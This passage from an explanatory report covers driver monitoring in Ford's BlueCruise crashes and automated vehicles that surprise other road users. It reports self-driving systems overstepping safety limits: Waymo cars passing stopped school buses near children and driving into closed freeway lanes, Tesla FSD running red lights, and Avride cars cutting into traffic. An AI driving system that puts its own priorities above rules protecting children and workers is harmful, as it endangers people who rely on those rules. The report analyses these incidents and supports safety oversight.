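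Better cameras and stricter timers would help with the two faults, but even a camera that measured gaze perfectly would miss drivers who look at the road and take nothing in. The NTSB separates deliberate misuse, such as texting, from unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering because nothing is happening. A driver whose mind is wandering can still have their eyes on the road. Drivers in Trent Victor's test-track experiments hit an obstacle while looking at it because they expected the car to deal with it.

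Expectation affects even what people see. In one laboratory study, half of the short video clips showed a hazard, and people could usually spot a sudden one from less than half a second of footage. When another team showed obvious hazards in only 1% of clips, people missed 57% of them. Some hazards on real roads, such as a stopped car in the fast lane at 3 a.m., are much rarer than that.

Tracking where a driver looks may also fail to reveal that they have been drinking. A hospital measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre in the Philadelphia driver's blood serum three and a half hours after the crash. Dividing by 1.2 to convert this to whole blood, then adding back the alcohol her body would have broken down since the crash, gives an estimate of 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash. That is about twice the 0.08 level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver impaired. A test also showed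 that she had used cannabis, but not how recently. A driver in that condition might look straight ahead and still fail to react, whether or not they were using a phone.

In San Antonio, the driver of the stopped Honda had been drinking. His blood alcohol was probably above 0.3, enough to make some people lose consciousness, which may be why he had stopped in the middle lane. Police found no sign that the Ford driver had been drinking.

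### Speed and automatic braking

Speed mattered more in Philadelphia than in San Antonio, where the Ford was about 5 mph over the limit. The curve in Philadelphia allowed a clear view of at least 160 metres, which gave the driver about 5 seconds at her speed, or less if the car that swerved around the Elantra had been blocking her view. At 45 mph she would have had 7.9 seconds.

The Mach-E had a function that reads speed limits and adjusts the cruise speed, but BlueCruise works without it. The function must have been off, since drivers can set it to at most 20 mph over the limit, and 72 mph was 27 over the 45 mph limit. Even if it had been on, it could have allowed 65 mph past the roadworks signs. The NTSB named Ford's "inadequate integration" of this function as a contributing cause of the crash.

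Both cars had automatic emergency braking switched on, but it did not activate in either. The Philadelphia car's software first registered the Elantra as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, from 15 metres away. It gave the detection a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the car brakes only at 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

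Newer cars should do better. A federal standard, which most new cars must meet from September 2029, requires them to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, day or night. They must at least begin to brake at speeds up to 90 mph. For the San Antonio crash, NTSB calculated that a car traveling at 74 mph would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph if it had braked just early enough to stop from 62 mph. In one analysis of rear-end crashes, that reduction in speed lowers the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. The standard does not require braking that early above 62 mph, so the calculation only illustrates what is possible. At 45 mph, a car that met the standard would have had to stop without hitting the Elantra.

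For these two crashes, better braking looks like a stronger remedy than better monitoring because it does not require the driver to act. But drivers of the 2022 Mach-E can switch off emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. Neither driver had done so, but it is hard to think of a good reason to allow it.

### What NTSB asked for, and the response

NTSB (2026) made six recommendations, including two to Ford that apply only to new vehicles. It recommended that Ford change its monitoring system to add up short glances, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone, and alert drivers sooner. It also recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit.

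Three of NTSB's recommendations went to NHTSA, which, unlike NTSB, can make rules. One would require similar monitoring in every new car with partial automation. The other two would have cars record what the automation was doing before a crash and notify the manufacturer when one happens. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from NTSB investigators. BlueCruise's hands-on mode works at up to 113 mph. In the sixth recommendation, NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines that include top speeds.

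NTSB's case page for Philadelphia lists the recommendations without a reply from Ford or NHTSA. NHTSA's earlier record gives little reason to expect quick action. After SAE International showed no interest in helping to write a performance standard for driver monitoring, NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that it had the expertise to write one by itself. It presented some early research that November but has not proposed a rule. A 2021 law also gave the government until November 2024 to require technology in new cars to prevent drunk driving. NHTSA missed that deadline and planned only to finish analysing public comments by November 2026.

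More people are using BlueCruise, and drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles with it, as Ford told Dnistran in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. That figure shows that the system is popular but not that it is safe, especially since Ford can take weeks to learn of a fatal crash. According to Levin in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else*, a second generation will steer through motorway interchanges, still with the driver supervising. It will appear first in an electric pickup costing roughly $30,000, so hands-free driving is moving into cheaper vehicles.

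### Whether alerts and lockouts change behaviour

Alerts change how drivers behave. In the month-long study of people new to Tesla's Autopilot, drivers learned to answer the first reminder before it escalated, but they also looked away more around each one. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, NTSB chair Homendy calls these results "extremely concerning" and describes drivers as learning the sequence of safeguards and finding "windows of opportunity" within it. Drivers can come to treat a 5-second limit as permission to stop paying attention for 5 seconds.

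Both Ford drivers roughly fit that description. Neither ignored an alert long enough to trigger the next stage, so a lockout for ignoring warnings would not have affected them. A lockout based on the number of alerts might have stopped the San Antonio driver, who received two within 21 seconds, but only if the limit were very low. It would still have missed the Philadelphia driver, who received one. On-road evidence on whether lockouts make people more careful over months is much more limited than the evidence on alerts.

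In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla in the United States, after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts, extra checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspension for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because updated cars were still crashing. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

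Crashes after an update do not prove that it failed, because two million cars would still have some crashes even if the update had halved the risk. But letting drivers reverse a safeguard against their own misuse is a weakness whether or not the update reduced crashes.

NHTSA's 2026 investigation of comma.ai raises the same problem for devices that add partial automation to existing cars. The company's device uses openpilot, the open-source software behind most of Wang and Zhou's recordings. The investigation concerns five crashes into stopped vehicles, in which three people died. It is not a finding of a defect, and the number of crashes does not show where the drivers were looking. Still, as in the Ford crashes, neither the system nor the driver stopped for a stationary vehicle. Because the software is open-source, a regulator also cannot assume that every car is running the same version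 of the monitoring.

### Ratings and rules

Without a US standard, private organisations have begun to rate these systems. IIHS published a test protocol in March 2024 that covers how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand, and how easily people can trick it. IIHS also wants the car to escalate alerts quickly, slow down if the driver does not respond, and then lock the driver out of the system. Of the first 14 systems it rated, one was acceptable, two were marginal and eleven were poor.

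BlueCruise was among the eleven. NTSB writes that IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated it favourably compared with other makers' systems, but that means little if most of those systems did badly. The two organisations also disagreed about some vehicles. Their ratings compare safeguards, and nobody has yet shown that cars with better safeguards crash less.

Europe has gone further, with Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, requiring eye-tracking for its top ratings. Version 1.1 of its protocol, from October 2025, is stricter than the 2022 Ford system on each point that mattered in the two crashes.

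| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The record does not quite show that a car built to the European protocol would have saved the Honda's driver. A 3-second limit would have triggered the second alert at least 2 seconds earlier, 10 or more seconds before the impact, but the driver did not use the 8 seconds he got. The running total might have helped more. It could have produced an extra alert well before the crash or none at all, depending on glances that the car did not record. A stronger reason to use a running total is that it would act on a habit of glancing away long before the one occasion when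 doing so leads to a crash.

The European Union also requires distraction warnings, in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver or the automation is steering. UN Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, applies specifically to partial automation. It requires the car to check that the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if not, and bring itself to a controlled stop if the driver never responds. Drivers who repeatedly fail to respond lose the use of the system until the car is restarted. The alert sequence and the lockout are therefore conditions of approval in countries that apply the regulation, while in the United States they remain the carmaker's choice.

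### False alarms and privacy

Stricter timers will produce more alerts that drivers think are undeserved. If a car checks the driver's glances over each 30-second period and wrongly finds fault in 1% of those periods, it will give 1.2 false alerts an hour, enough to annoy a daily commuter. Annoyed drivers may ignore the alerts, look for a way around the system or stop using it. If they stop using it, that is not obviously bad for safety, but carmakers will see it as a problem.

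The Mach-E treats a look through a side window the same as a look at the footwell. This hardly matters with a 5-second timer, because nobody checks the next lane for that long. But if the car added up all such looks, it could warn a careful driver for scanning the traffic. A system that keeps a running total therefore also needs to distinguish looks at traffic from looks elsewhere. The risk of false warnings is a reason to design the alerts well, but a weak reason to count a fifth-of-a-second glance at the road as attention.

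A camera pointed at the driver's face also intrudes on the driver's privacy, more so if the pictures leave the car. They don't have to, because the car itself can work out where the driver is looking, as the Mach-E does. Its camera module saves data only around a crash or hard braking, and that data includes a single picture. Ford's wider data programmes do send information to the company, including when drivers look away. Drivers must agree to share data before first using BlueCruise, but they can opt out later and keep the system.

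The NTSB's recommendations would increase the amount of recording. Drivers might object because recordings can incriminate them, as the still image from Philadelphia is the main evidence that the driver was holding a phone. The fault in the camera is also known only because of that image. A reasonable policy would be to keep gaze data in the car unless there is a crash, and to send the manufacturer only the fact of the crash and whether the automation was on. This would meet most of the recommendations without creating a video record of everyone's commute.

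### A job people do badly

The most basic objection to driver monitoring is that it tries to hold people to a task they are unfit for. Homendy comes close to making this objection. She cites a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at noticing conflicts between aircraft when they only monitored traffic than when they directed it, especially when traffic was heavy. She uses adaptive cruise control in her Subaru but leaves the lane centring off: "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted."

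Monitoring does little about short lapses. An alert after 3 or 5 seconds comes too late for a hazard that is 4 seconds away, and a driver whose mind wanders gets no alert at all. Monitoring still has some value because a working camera can stop a driver from reading for minutes on end or climbing into the back, as people in Google's trial did when the only safeguard was their promise to pay attention.

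An alternative is to give the driver more to do. Some systems let the driver and the car steer together and hold the lane less exactly, so the driver can feel that their steering is needed. One study found that this kept people more engaged. Another found that with newer systems that steer for longer without a break, drivers did considerably more things other than driving than they did with an earlier system from the same maker. The NTSB thinks that keeping drivers involved by design is a stronger approach than warning them. The research it cites suggests the same, but that research measures engagement, not crashes.

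Shared steering works only when the driver's hands are on the wheel. Ford sells hands-free BlueCruise by subscription, and drivers who let it lapse keep the hands-on version, which may be safer.

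## Automated driving that other road users do not expect

A driver monitoring system can influence only the person at the wheel, while everyone outside the car has to predict what the car will do next. An expectancy violation is behaviour that differs from what other road users predict in that situation, whether or not it is legal. Andriola, Chitturi and colleagues (2026) note in *Road User-Automated Vehicle Expectancies, Interactions, and Safety* that drivers can handle a range of behaviour but may respond badly to behaviour at the edge of that range or outside it.

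### Surprising, illegal or mistaken

Behaviour can surprise people without being illegal, and the reverse is also true.

| | Other drivers expect it | Other drivers do not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Stopping at a red light | Stopping halfway through a turn for an oncoming car that is still far away |
| Illegal | Rolling slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction | Driving round a school bus while children are getting off |

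A driving error is also different from driving that surprises other road users. If a car brakes for a shadow, its software has made a mistake. If it brakes for a child whom the driver behind cannot see, it has done the right thing, but that driver is just as surprised. A car that mistakes a plastic bag for an obstacle and slows slightly has made an error that probably nobody notices.

To "expect" something of other drivers can mean to predict that they will do it or to be entitled to have them do it. A school bus driver who sees cars pass the bus's stop arm every week predicts that some will, but is still entitled to expect that none do. Prediction matters most between two drivers who are watching each other, while entitlement matters more for a six-year-old stepping off a bus, who may not be looking at the traffic.

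Most known cases involve automated vehicles braking without a visible cause, hesitating at turns, violating rules that others rely on, or merging too assertively. Braking and hesitating are usually legal and mainly endanger the people behind. Violating a rule endangers anyone who was relying on it, and an assertive merge forces another driver to make room.

### Braking without a visible cause

Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), one second apart, so the gap between them is 15 metres. The car in front brakes to a stop for no reason that the driver behind can see. That driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes hard, at 6 m/s². The distance needed to stop from speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and deceleration *a*, is

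*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 15 × 1.5 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 41.3 m

The room available is the gap plus the distance the front car covers while braking, which depends on how hard it brakes.

| | Front car brakes at 3 m/s² | Front car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Front car's braking distance | 37.5 m | 18.8 m |
| Initial gap | 15 m | 15 m |
| Room for the car behind | 52.5 m | 33.8 m |
| Distance the car behind needs | 41.3 m | 41.3 m |
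| Result | Stops in time | Collides |

If the front car brakes gently, the cars stay at least about 8 metres apart. If it brakes hard, they collide after 2.4 seconds, with the car behind going 9 m/s (32 km/h) faster than the one in front. The driver behind cannot stop in time if the front car brakes harder than about 4.3 m/s².

Surprise matters because it slows the driver's reaction. If the driver behind reacted in 1 second instead of 1.5, the cars would just avoid touching even with hard braking. A driver who can see a pedestrian stepping out, or brake lights further ahead, might react that quickly, but one who sees an empty road ahead of the braking car may lose time wondering whether it is really stopping.

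The driver behind is also following too closely, since a two-second gap would have been enough in both cases, and the law would usually blame that driver for the crash. But many people drive one second behind the next car, so a car that brakes hard for no reason will eventually do so with someone close behind it.

Much of the evidence on unexplained braking concerns partial automation (Level 2). In October 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an update to FSD, then in beta testing, caused false collision warnings and sudden emergency braking. The company traced the fault to a break in communication between two chips and corrected it with another update. In February 2022 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. The agency had 354 complaints of cars braking suddenly with driver assistance on, often several times in one drive, but knew of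 no crashes or injuries. By May it had 758.

Complaints are a poor measure of the danger from unexpected automated braking. They come from people inside the braking car, while a driver behind who had to swerve would rarely know that automation was involved. Complaints are also weak evidence of how often such braking happens, because most owners don't complain.

Reducing false braking has a drawback, as the limits Ford and Uber placed on their cars' braking showed. A better compromise is for the car to brake early and gently while the hazard is still uncertain, and to brake hard only when necessary. In the example, halving the braking force prevents the collision, provided the car has the extra 19 metres it needs to stop.

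### Hesitation at turns

Andriola and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, looked for violated expectations in 555 crashes involving automated vehicles from Waymo and from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. The crashes date from 2014 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's software. The researchers compared them with 39,270 sampled crashes between human-driven vehicles in western U.S. cities.

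They turned each crash into a sequence of events, such as "turns right, stops, yields, is hit by second vehicle". They measured the difference between two sequences by the edits needed to turn one into the other. Adding or deleting an event counts as 1 and replacing one counts as 2, so the example above is 2 away from "stops, is hit by second vehicle". An algorithm then grouped similar sequences into 13 clusters of automated-vehicle crashes and 16 of human-driver crashes.

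The clearest difference was at turns. Among crashes involving a turning automated vehicle, rear-end collisions made up 89% of the right-turn group and 83% of the left-turn group. In the matching human groups, most crashes were collisions at an angle, typically between a turning car and someone coming from another direction.

In one crash report, a Waymo car moved off when the light turned green, then stopped to yield to oncoming traffic, and the car behind hit its bumper at about 5 mph. In another, a Waymo car was waiting to turn right on a red light when the car behind hit it at about 3 mph. The researchers infer that the automated vehicles' caution surprised the drivers behind.

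Human drivers also acted in ways the automated vehicles had apparently not predicted. Most of the 36 crashes in the vehicle-crossing group involved another driver running a red light or a stop sign. In one, an Audi rolled through a stop sign and hit a self-driving Lexus that had already begun to brake. Automated vehicles were sometimes at fault too. A Cruise car entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine with its emergency lights on. The fire crew could reasonably have expected the car to give way.

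It is less certain that violated expectations caused these crashes. The companies wrote the crash reports, and nobody asked the other drivers what they had expected. A driver who hits a waiting car at 3 mph may have been looking left for a gap in traffic, which also happens behind human drivers. The researchers classed 76 crashes as turning crashes but did not count how many involved a surprised driver. Their evidence makes it plausible that such surprises contribute to crashes, but does not show how many they cause.

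### Who goes first at an all-way stop

At an all-way stop, every approach has a stop sign and no road has priority, so drivers work out who goes first by watching one another. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed about 2,600 encounters at such junctions, using data from sensors on Waymo's vehicles and Lyft's test cars.

The researchers measured the time between the first vehicle leaving the point where the two paths met and the second vehicle reaching it. They also calculated the hardest braking the second vehicle would have needed, at any moment of its approach, to stop before that point. For example, a car 20 metres away and travelling at 6 m/s must brake at 6²/(2 × 20) = 0.9 m/s². The table gives averages for vehicles whose paths crossed.

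| | Human first, human second | Automated first, human second | Human first, automated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap, Waymo data | 4.1 s | 3.8 s | 5.3 s |
| Time gap, Lyft data | 4.7 s | 3.9 s | 7.4 s |
| Braking required, Waymo data | 0.53 m/s² | 0.69 m/s² | 0.39 m/s² |
| Braking required, Lyft data | 0.61 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² | 0.65 m/s² |

Where two paths crossed, automated vehicles that went second left larger gaps than human drivers did. But when an automated vehicle went first, the human driver behind it needed to brake harder than behind another human. The pattern was much the same where the paths merged. Rahmani and colleagues call this a paradox and suggest that people start braking too late because they cannot tell whether a cautious automated vehicle is yielding or proceeding.

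The measurements don't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The researchers also use the braking figure to gauge how aggressively the first vehicle behaved, and a car that pushed in would raise it just as a hesitant one might. Even 0.9 m/s² is gentle braking, far below the 6 m/s² of an emergency stop, so the averages suggest inconvenience more than danger.

The difference between the two companies may be more informative. Lyft's cars were more cautious than Waymo's and left gaps of more than 7 seconds when they went second. The researchers estimated, at each moment of the approach, which vehicle would arrive first if neither changed speed. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had more often been on course to arrive second than those who went ahead of a Waymo car, which suggests that they sped up or refused to give way. Waymo's cars drove more like people, and drivers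 seemed to take advantage of them less. However, the Lyft data came from Palo Alto and Waymo's from six cities, so local driving habits could explain some of the difference.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from its side. Children may cross the road in front of the bus and rely on traffic to remain stopped.

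*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, in which an unsupervised Waymo car came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation based on a single media report of the incident. It judged earlier incidents likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

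NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Afterwards, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way, breaking a rule that protects children.

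Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize staying stopped for the bus. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

By then, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents. In one, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating at certain times, and Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether the company had done so or planned to.

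### A wrong answer from Michigan

Incidents continued after the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, two months after the update. A bus was picking up students on a road with no central divider, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

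Waymo's cars can request remote assistance from a person who gives advice but does not drive. One car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to an agent in Novi, Michigan. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

Software that correctly waits for school buses will still fail if a human tells it that the bus isn't signalling. The NTSB has not yet determined why the remote agent answered incorrectly or named a probable cause. One possible safeguard is to let a remote "Yes" keep the car waiting but require confirmation of a "No" if the cameras still show what might be a stop arm. Some cars would then wait too long behind parked buses, which is a much milder expectancy violation.

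Five of the six vehicles that broke the law that morning had human drivers. Three cars passed the bus from behind while the Waymo car waited, another passed in the lane beside the Waymo, and the car behind the Waymo followed it past the bus. This makes the Waymo's behaviour less unusual but no safer. A company can also correct thousands of automated cars at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

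### Why NHTSA reopened the question

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. The query will look for the causes of these later incidents.

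This is good evidence that the fix was incomplete, but weak evidence that it had no effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the year after it included roughly eight months of school. Even if the fix had halved the monthly number of incidents, there would have been twice as many in the year after it as in the two months before. Bus drivers and officials were also watching for Waymo cars by then, so they may have reported more of the incidents that occurred. A rate per school-bus encounter would show whether the fix helped, but even the total number of incidents is confidential and does not appear in the public file.

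Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If true, this is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and police do not cite every violation.

### Closed lanes and police signals

Roadworkers rely on drivers to stay out of closed lanes, just as children rely on them to stop for a school bus's stop arm. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo said its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, because they either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports six incidents in Phoenix, where cars missed signs for closed ramps, and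 seven around San Francisco, where cars drove between the cones.

Waymo cars had eight incidents in closed lanes from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Another Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

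Two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, were reported on 30 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. No one was hurt in the freeway incidents covered by the recall, but a worker standing behind cones has little chance of avoiding a car at freeway speed.

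### Merging too assertively

Avride, a robotaxi developer that works with Uber, had almost the opposite problem to Lyft. According to The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving automated systems, NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which caused a minor injury. Avride's cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or into their path, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit objects that partly blocked the lane. The agency said this might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

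Those are separate faults. Hitting a stationary object is a driving error whatever anyone expected. Changing lanes into a gap that is too small also disrupts another driver's plans by taking away the following distance they had chosen. If a car cuts in 8 metres ahead at 15 m/s, the driver behind is left following at about half a second and, by the earlier arithmetic, could not stop in time if the car ahead braked hard.

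On 20 August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because its software might change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. It was due to update them all by the end of the month. The company said incidents had been declining relative to its mileage, which may be true, but 16 crashes is a lot for a fleet of that size. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat in every crash, but a monitor has very little time to stop a car that suddenly moves sideways.

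### Traffic violations with a driver on board

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million Teslas with FSD after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. The agency said FSD had "induced vehicle behavior that violated traffic safety laws", according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The reports included cars driving through red lights and turning into oncoming lanes.

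Someone crossing on a green light cannot see whether an approaching car is driving itself, or whether its driver is ready to brake. They expect it to stop at the red light. An overreliant driver also expects FSD to stop the car, so one software failure can surprise them both. Even if such failures are rare, NHTSA's concern makes sense, because the driver has only a second or two to notice that the system is running a red light.

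### Copying people or keeping to the rules

If surprise causes crashes, one remedy is to make automated vehicles drive as people do. Other road users already know how to deal with human drivers, and the junction study suggests that they treated the more humanlike cars better. Excessive caution can also provoke the behaviour it is meant to prevent, if people learn that the car will always give way. On this view, strictly following every rule is itself hazardous when other road users don't.

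An early release of Tesla's FSD let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph if they detected no one nearby, as many people do. In February 2022, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars to remove the feature. A slow roll through an empty junction surprises nobody, but the feature's safety depended on the software's ability to tell whether the junction was empty. A full stop gives both the car and any pedestrian it has missed a little more time to react.

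Automated cars that copied human drivers would also copy habits that kill people, such as speeding and following too closely. Driving habits also vary by place, and what is normal in Los Angeles might alarm people in a small town. Even when several drivers do the same thing, they can all be wrong, as when five human drivers passed a school bus on a street in Austin.

Following traffic rules strictly can also cause problems. A car that never crosses a solid line cannot get round a broken-down lorry, and a green light does not apply when an officer signals the car to stop. Traffic law also leaves much to judgement. It may require a turning driver to yield to oncoming traffic, but it doesn't specify whether a car 80 metres away is close enough to wait for.

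Separating driving style from traffic rules resolves most of the disagreement. The law allows a wide range in how early a car slows, how briskly it sets off and how large a gap it accepts. Automated cars that drive like competent humans within that range should surprise other road users less, with few drawbacks. A few rules, including those on school-bus stop arms, red lights, closed lanes and police signals, protect people who cannot defend themselves if a car violates them. Automated cars should follow those rules even where many drivers ignore them.

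Waymo's recalls support treating such rules as limits rather than as one consideration among many. According to the company, its cars passed school buses because they prioritized not blocking the bus, and some entered construction zones because they prioritized avoiding other hazards. Both aims are sensible, but neither should have outweighed the rule there. The hard part is writing the exceptions that the limit still needs, such as moving out of the way of an ambulance when it is safe.

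Making automated cars drive more like humans could still have drawbacks. Andriola and colleagues found that in the later years of their data, turning crashes made up a falling share of automated-vehicle crashes, while collisions with objects and crashes on narrow streets made up a growing share. They suggest that companies had made their cars less hesitant and that this led to other kinds of crash. The evidence for this is weak because the shares must add up to 100%, so a fall in one raises the others even if nothing else changes.

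Rahmani and colleagues suggest some standardisation between manufacturers, so that people don't have to learn what to expect from each make of car. This would help most with driving style, which differed enough between Waymo and Lyft cars that other drivers treated them differently. Nobody yet knows what the standard should be, and setting it too early could preserve a style that suited one year's software.

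## How human drivers adapt to automated cars, and what crash records show

People who often meet automated cars will learn what to expect of them, whether or not manufacturers agree on a driving style. Behavioural adaptation is the resulting change in how people drive. They may follow an automated car more closely because it seems predictable, copy the gaps it leaves, or pull out in front of it because it always gives way.

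### Following distance

*Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026) tested whether drivers respond to how a car looks or to how it drives. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 47 drivers each made four drives. The vehicles around them looked either ordinary or automated, and drove either like people (slightly over the speed limit, with varying gaps) or like automated cars (at the limit, with constant gaps).

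Each drive ended on a single-lane road behind a slow queue, where the researchers measured how the driver followed the last car. That car kept to one of two set speed profiles regardless of its appearance, so participants could know its driving style only from what they had seen earlier in the drive. The researchers then fitted a standard car-following model to each drive. In this model, the distance a driver wants to keep is

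*s* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*))

where *s*₀ is the gap at a standstill, *v* the driver's speed, *T* the time gap the driver considers safe, Δ*v* the closing speed, *a* the driver's maximum acceleration and *b* a comfortable rate of braking.

Drivers stopped about 1.5 metres closer to a car that looked automated. When the cars also drove like automated ones, the typical safe time gap was 0.45 seconds shorter than in ordinary traffic, but this difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, it would amount to about 6 metres at 50 km/h and would matter more than the 1.5-metre difference at standstill.

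Even the 1.5-metre estimate is uncertain. A simpler test comparing the four conditions found no significant difference in the standstill gap. Drivers also stopped 2 to 3 metres closer on their second and fourth drives than on their first, so getting used to the simulator may have mattered more than the car's appearance. The estimate is for a car that looks automated but drives like a person. If the car also drives like an automated one, another term in the model cancels nearly all of the effect, although that term is uncertain too.

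A larger experiment at the University of Padua found clearer changes. Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi (2026) had 160 people drive on a simulated motorway where automated cars made up 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the traffic. The researchers measured time headway, the time between one vehicle passing a point and the next vehicle reaching it. The table shows how much time headway changed compared with traffic without automated cars.

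| Share of automated cars | Aggressive automated cars | Cautious automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −11.1% | −9.9% |
| 50% | −8.6% | −16.6% |
| 75% | −13.2% | −17.3% |

With the largest reduction, a driver who normally keeps a 2-second gap would keep a gap of about 1.65 seconds. At 130 km/h, that is 60 metres instead of 72.

Copying does not explain this pattern well. A traffic model based on the same experiment, described in *Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues, 2025), gave aggressive automated cars a headway of 1 second and cautious ones 3 seconds. The human-driven cars in the simulator averaged 1.33 seconds. If drivers had copied the cautious cars, they would have left more room, but they left less.

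A 2023 simulator study by de Zwart and colleagues provides better evidence that drivers copy the gaps automated cars keep. The automated cars in the study kept very short gaps and looked like any other car. As their share rose from 0% to 50% and then 100%, participants' median headway fell from 2.09 seconds to 1.70 and then 1.35. But Stange and colleagues also found that people followed more closely as the share of automated cars rose, even though the automated cars in their study kept a headway of at least 2.75 seconds.

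Saljoqi and colleagues expected people to follow cautious cars closely because such cars rarely force them to brake. Impatience could also make them follow closely. The simulated motorway carried 2,400 vehicles an hour on two lanes, or one every 3 seconds in each lane. If most cars keep a 3-second gap, the road is nearly full, and a driver waiting to overtake may move closer to the car in front.

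Shorter gaps are less dangerous if traffic also flows more smoothly, and some evidence suggests that it does. In the Padua experiment, drivers matched the speed of the car ahead 4.5% to 6.2% more steadily when automated cars were present. In a field test that Reddy and colleagues cite, people's speed varied 18.8% less when they drove behind a car that used an automated car's speed profile. Smoother flow helps little, however, if the car in front suddenly brakes hard.

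### Gaps on real roads

Data from real traffic show a change in the same direction, but a much smaller one. In recordings that Waymo has released, Wen and colleagues found that people stayed an average of 2.23 seconds behind automated cars and 2.38 seconds behind other human drivers. The gap behind automated cars was about 6% shorter, or roughly 2 metres at 15 m/s.

Errors in the data could matter for a difference that small. Hamdar and Talebpour (2025) warn that Waymo processes the recordings with undisclosed methods, publishes no error figures, and cuts the recordings into 20-second clips. Such a short clip cannot show whether a driver has followed a Waymo car for a minute or has just pulled in behind it.

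Rajia, Naka and colleagues (2025) analysed Waymo and Lyft data in *Crash Risk Assessment in a Mixed Traffic Environment of Autonomous and Human-Driven* and found that automated cars leave larger gaps than human drivers do. Their models predict that crash risk would fall by 33.8% or 66.3% if three-quarters of vehicles were automated. These predictions could be too optimistic if people keep shortening their own gaps as automated cars become common.

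### Who takes advantage

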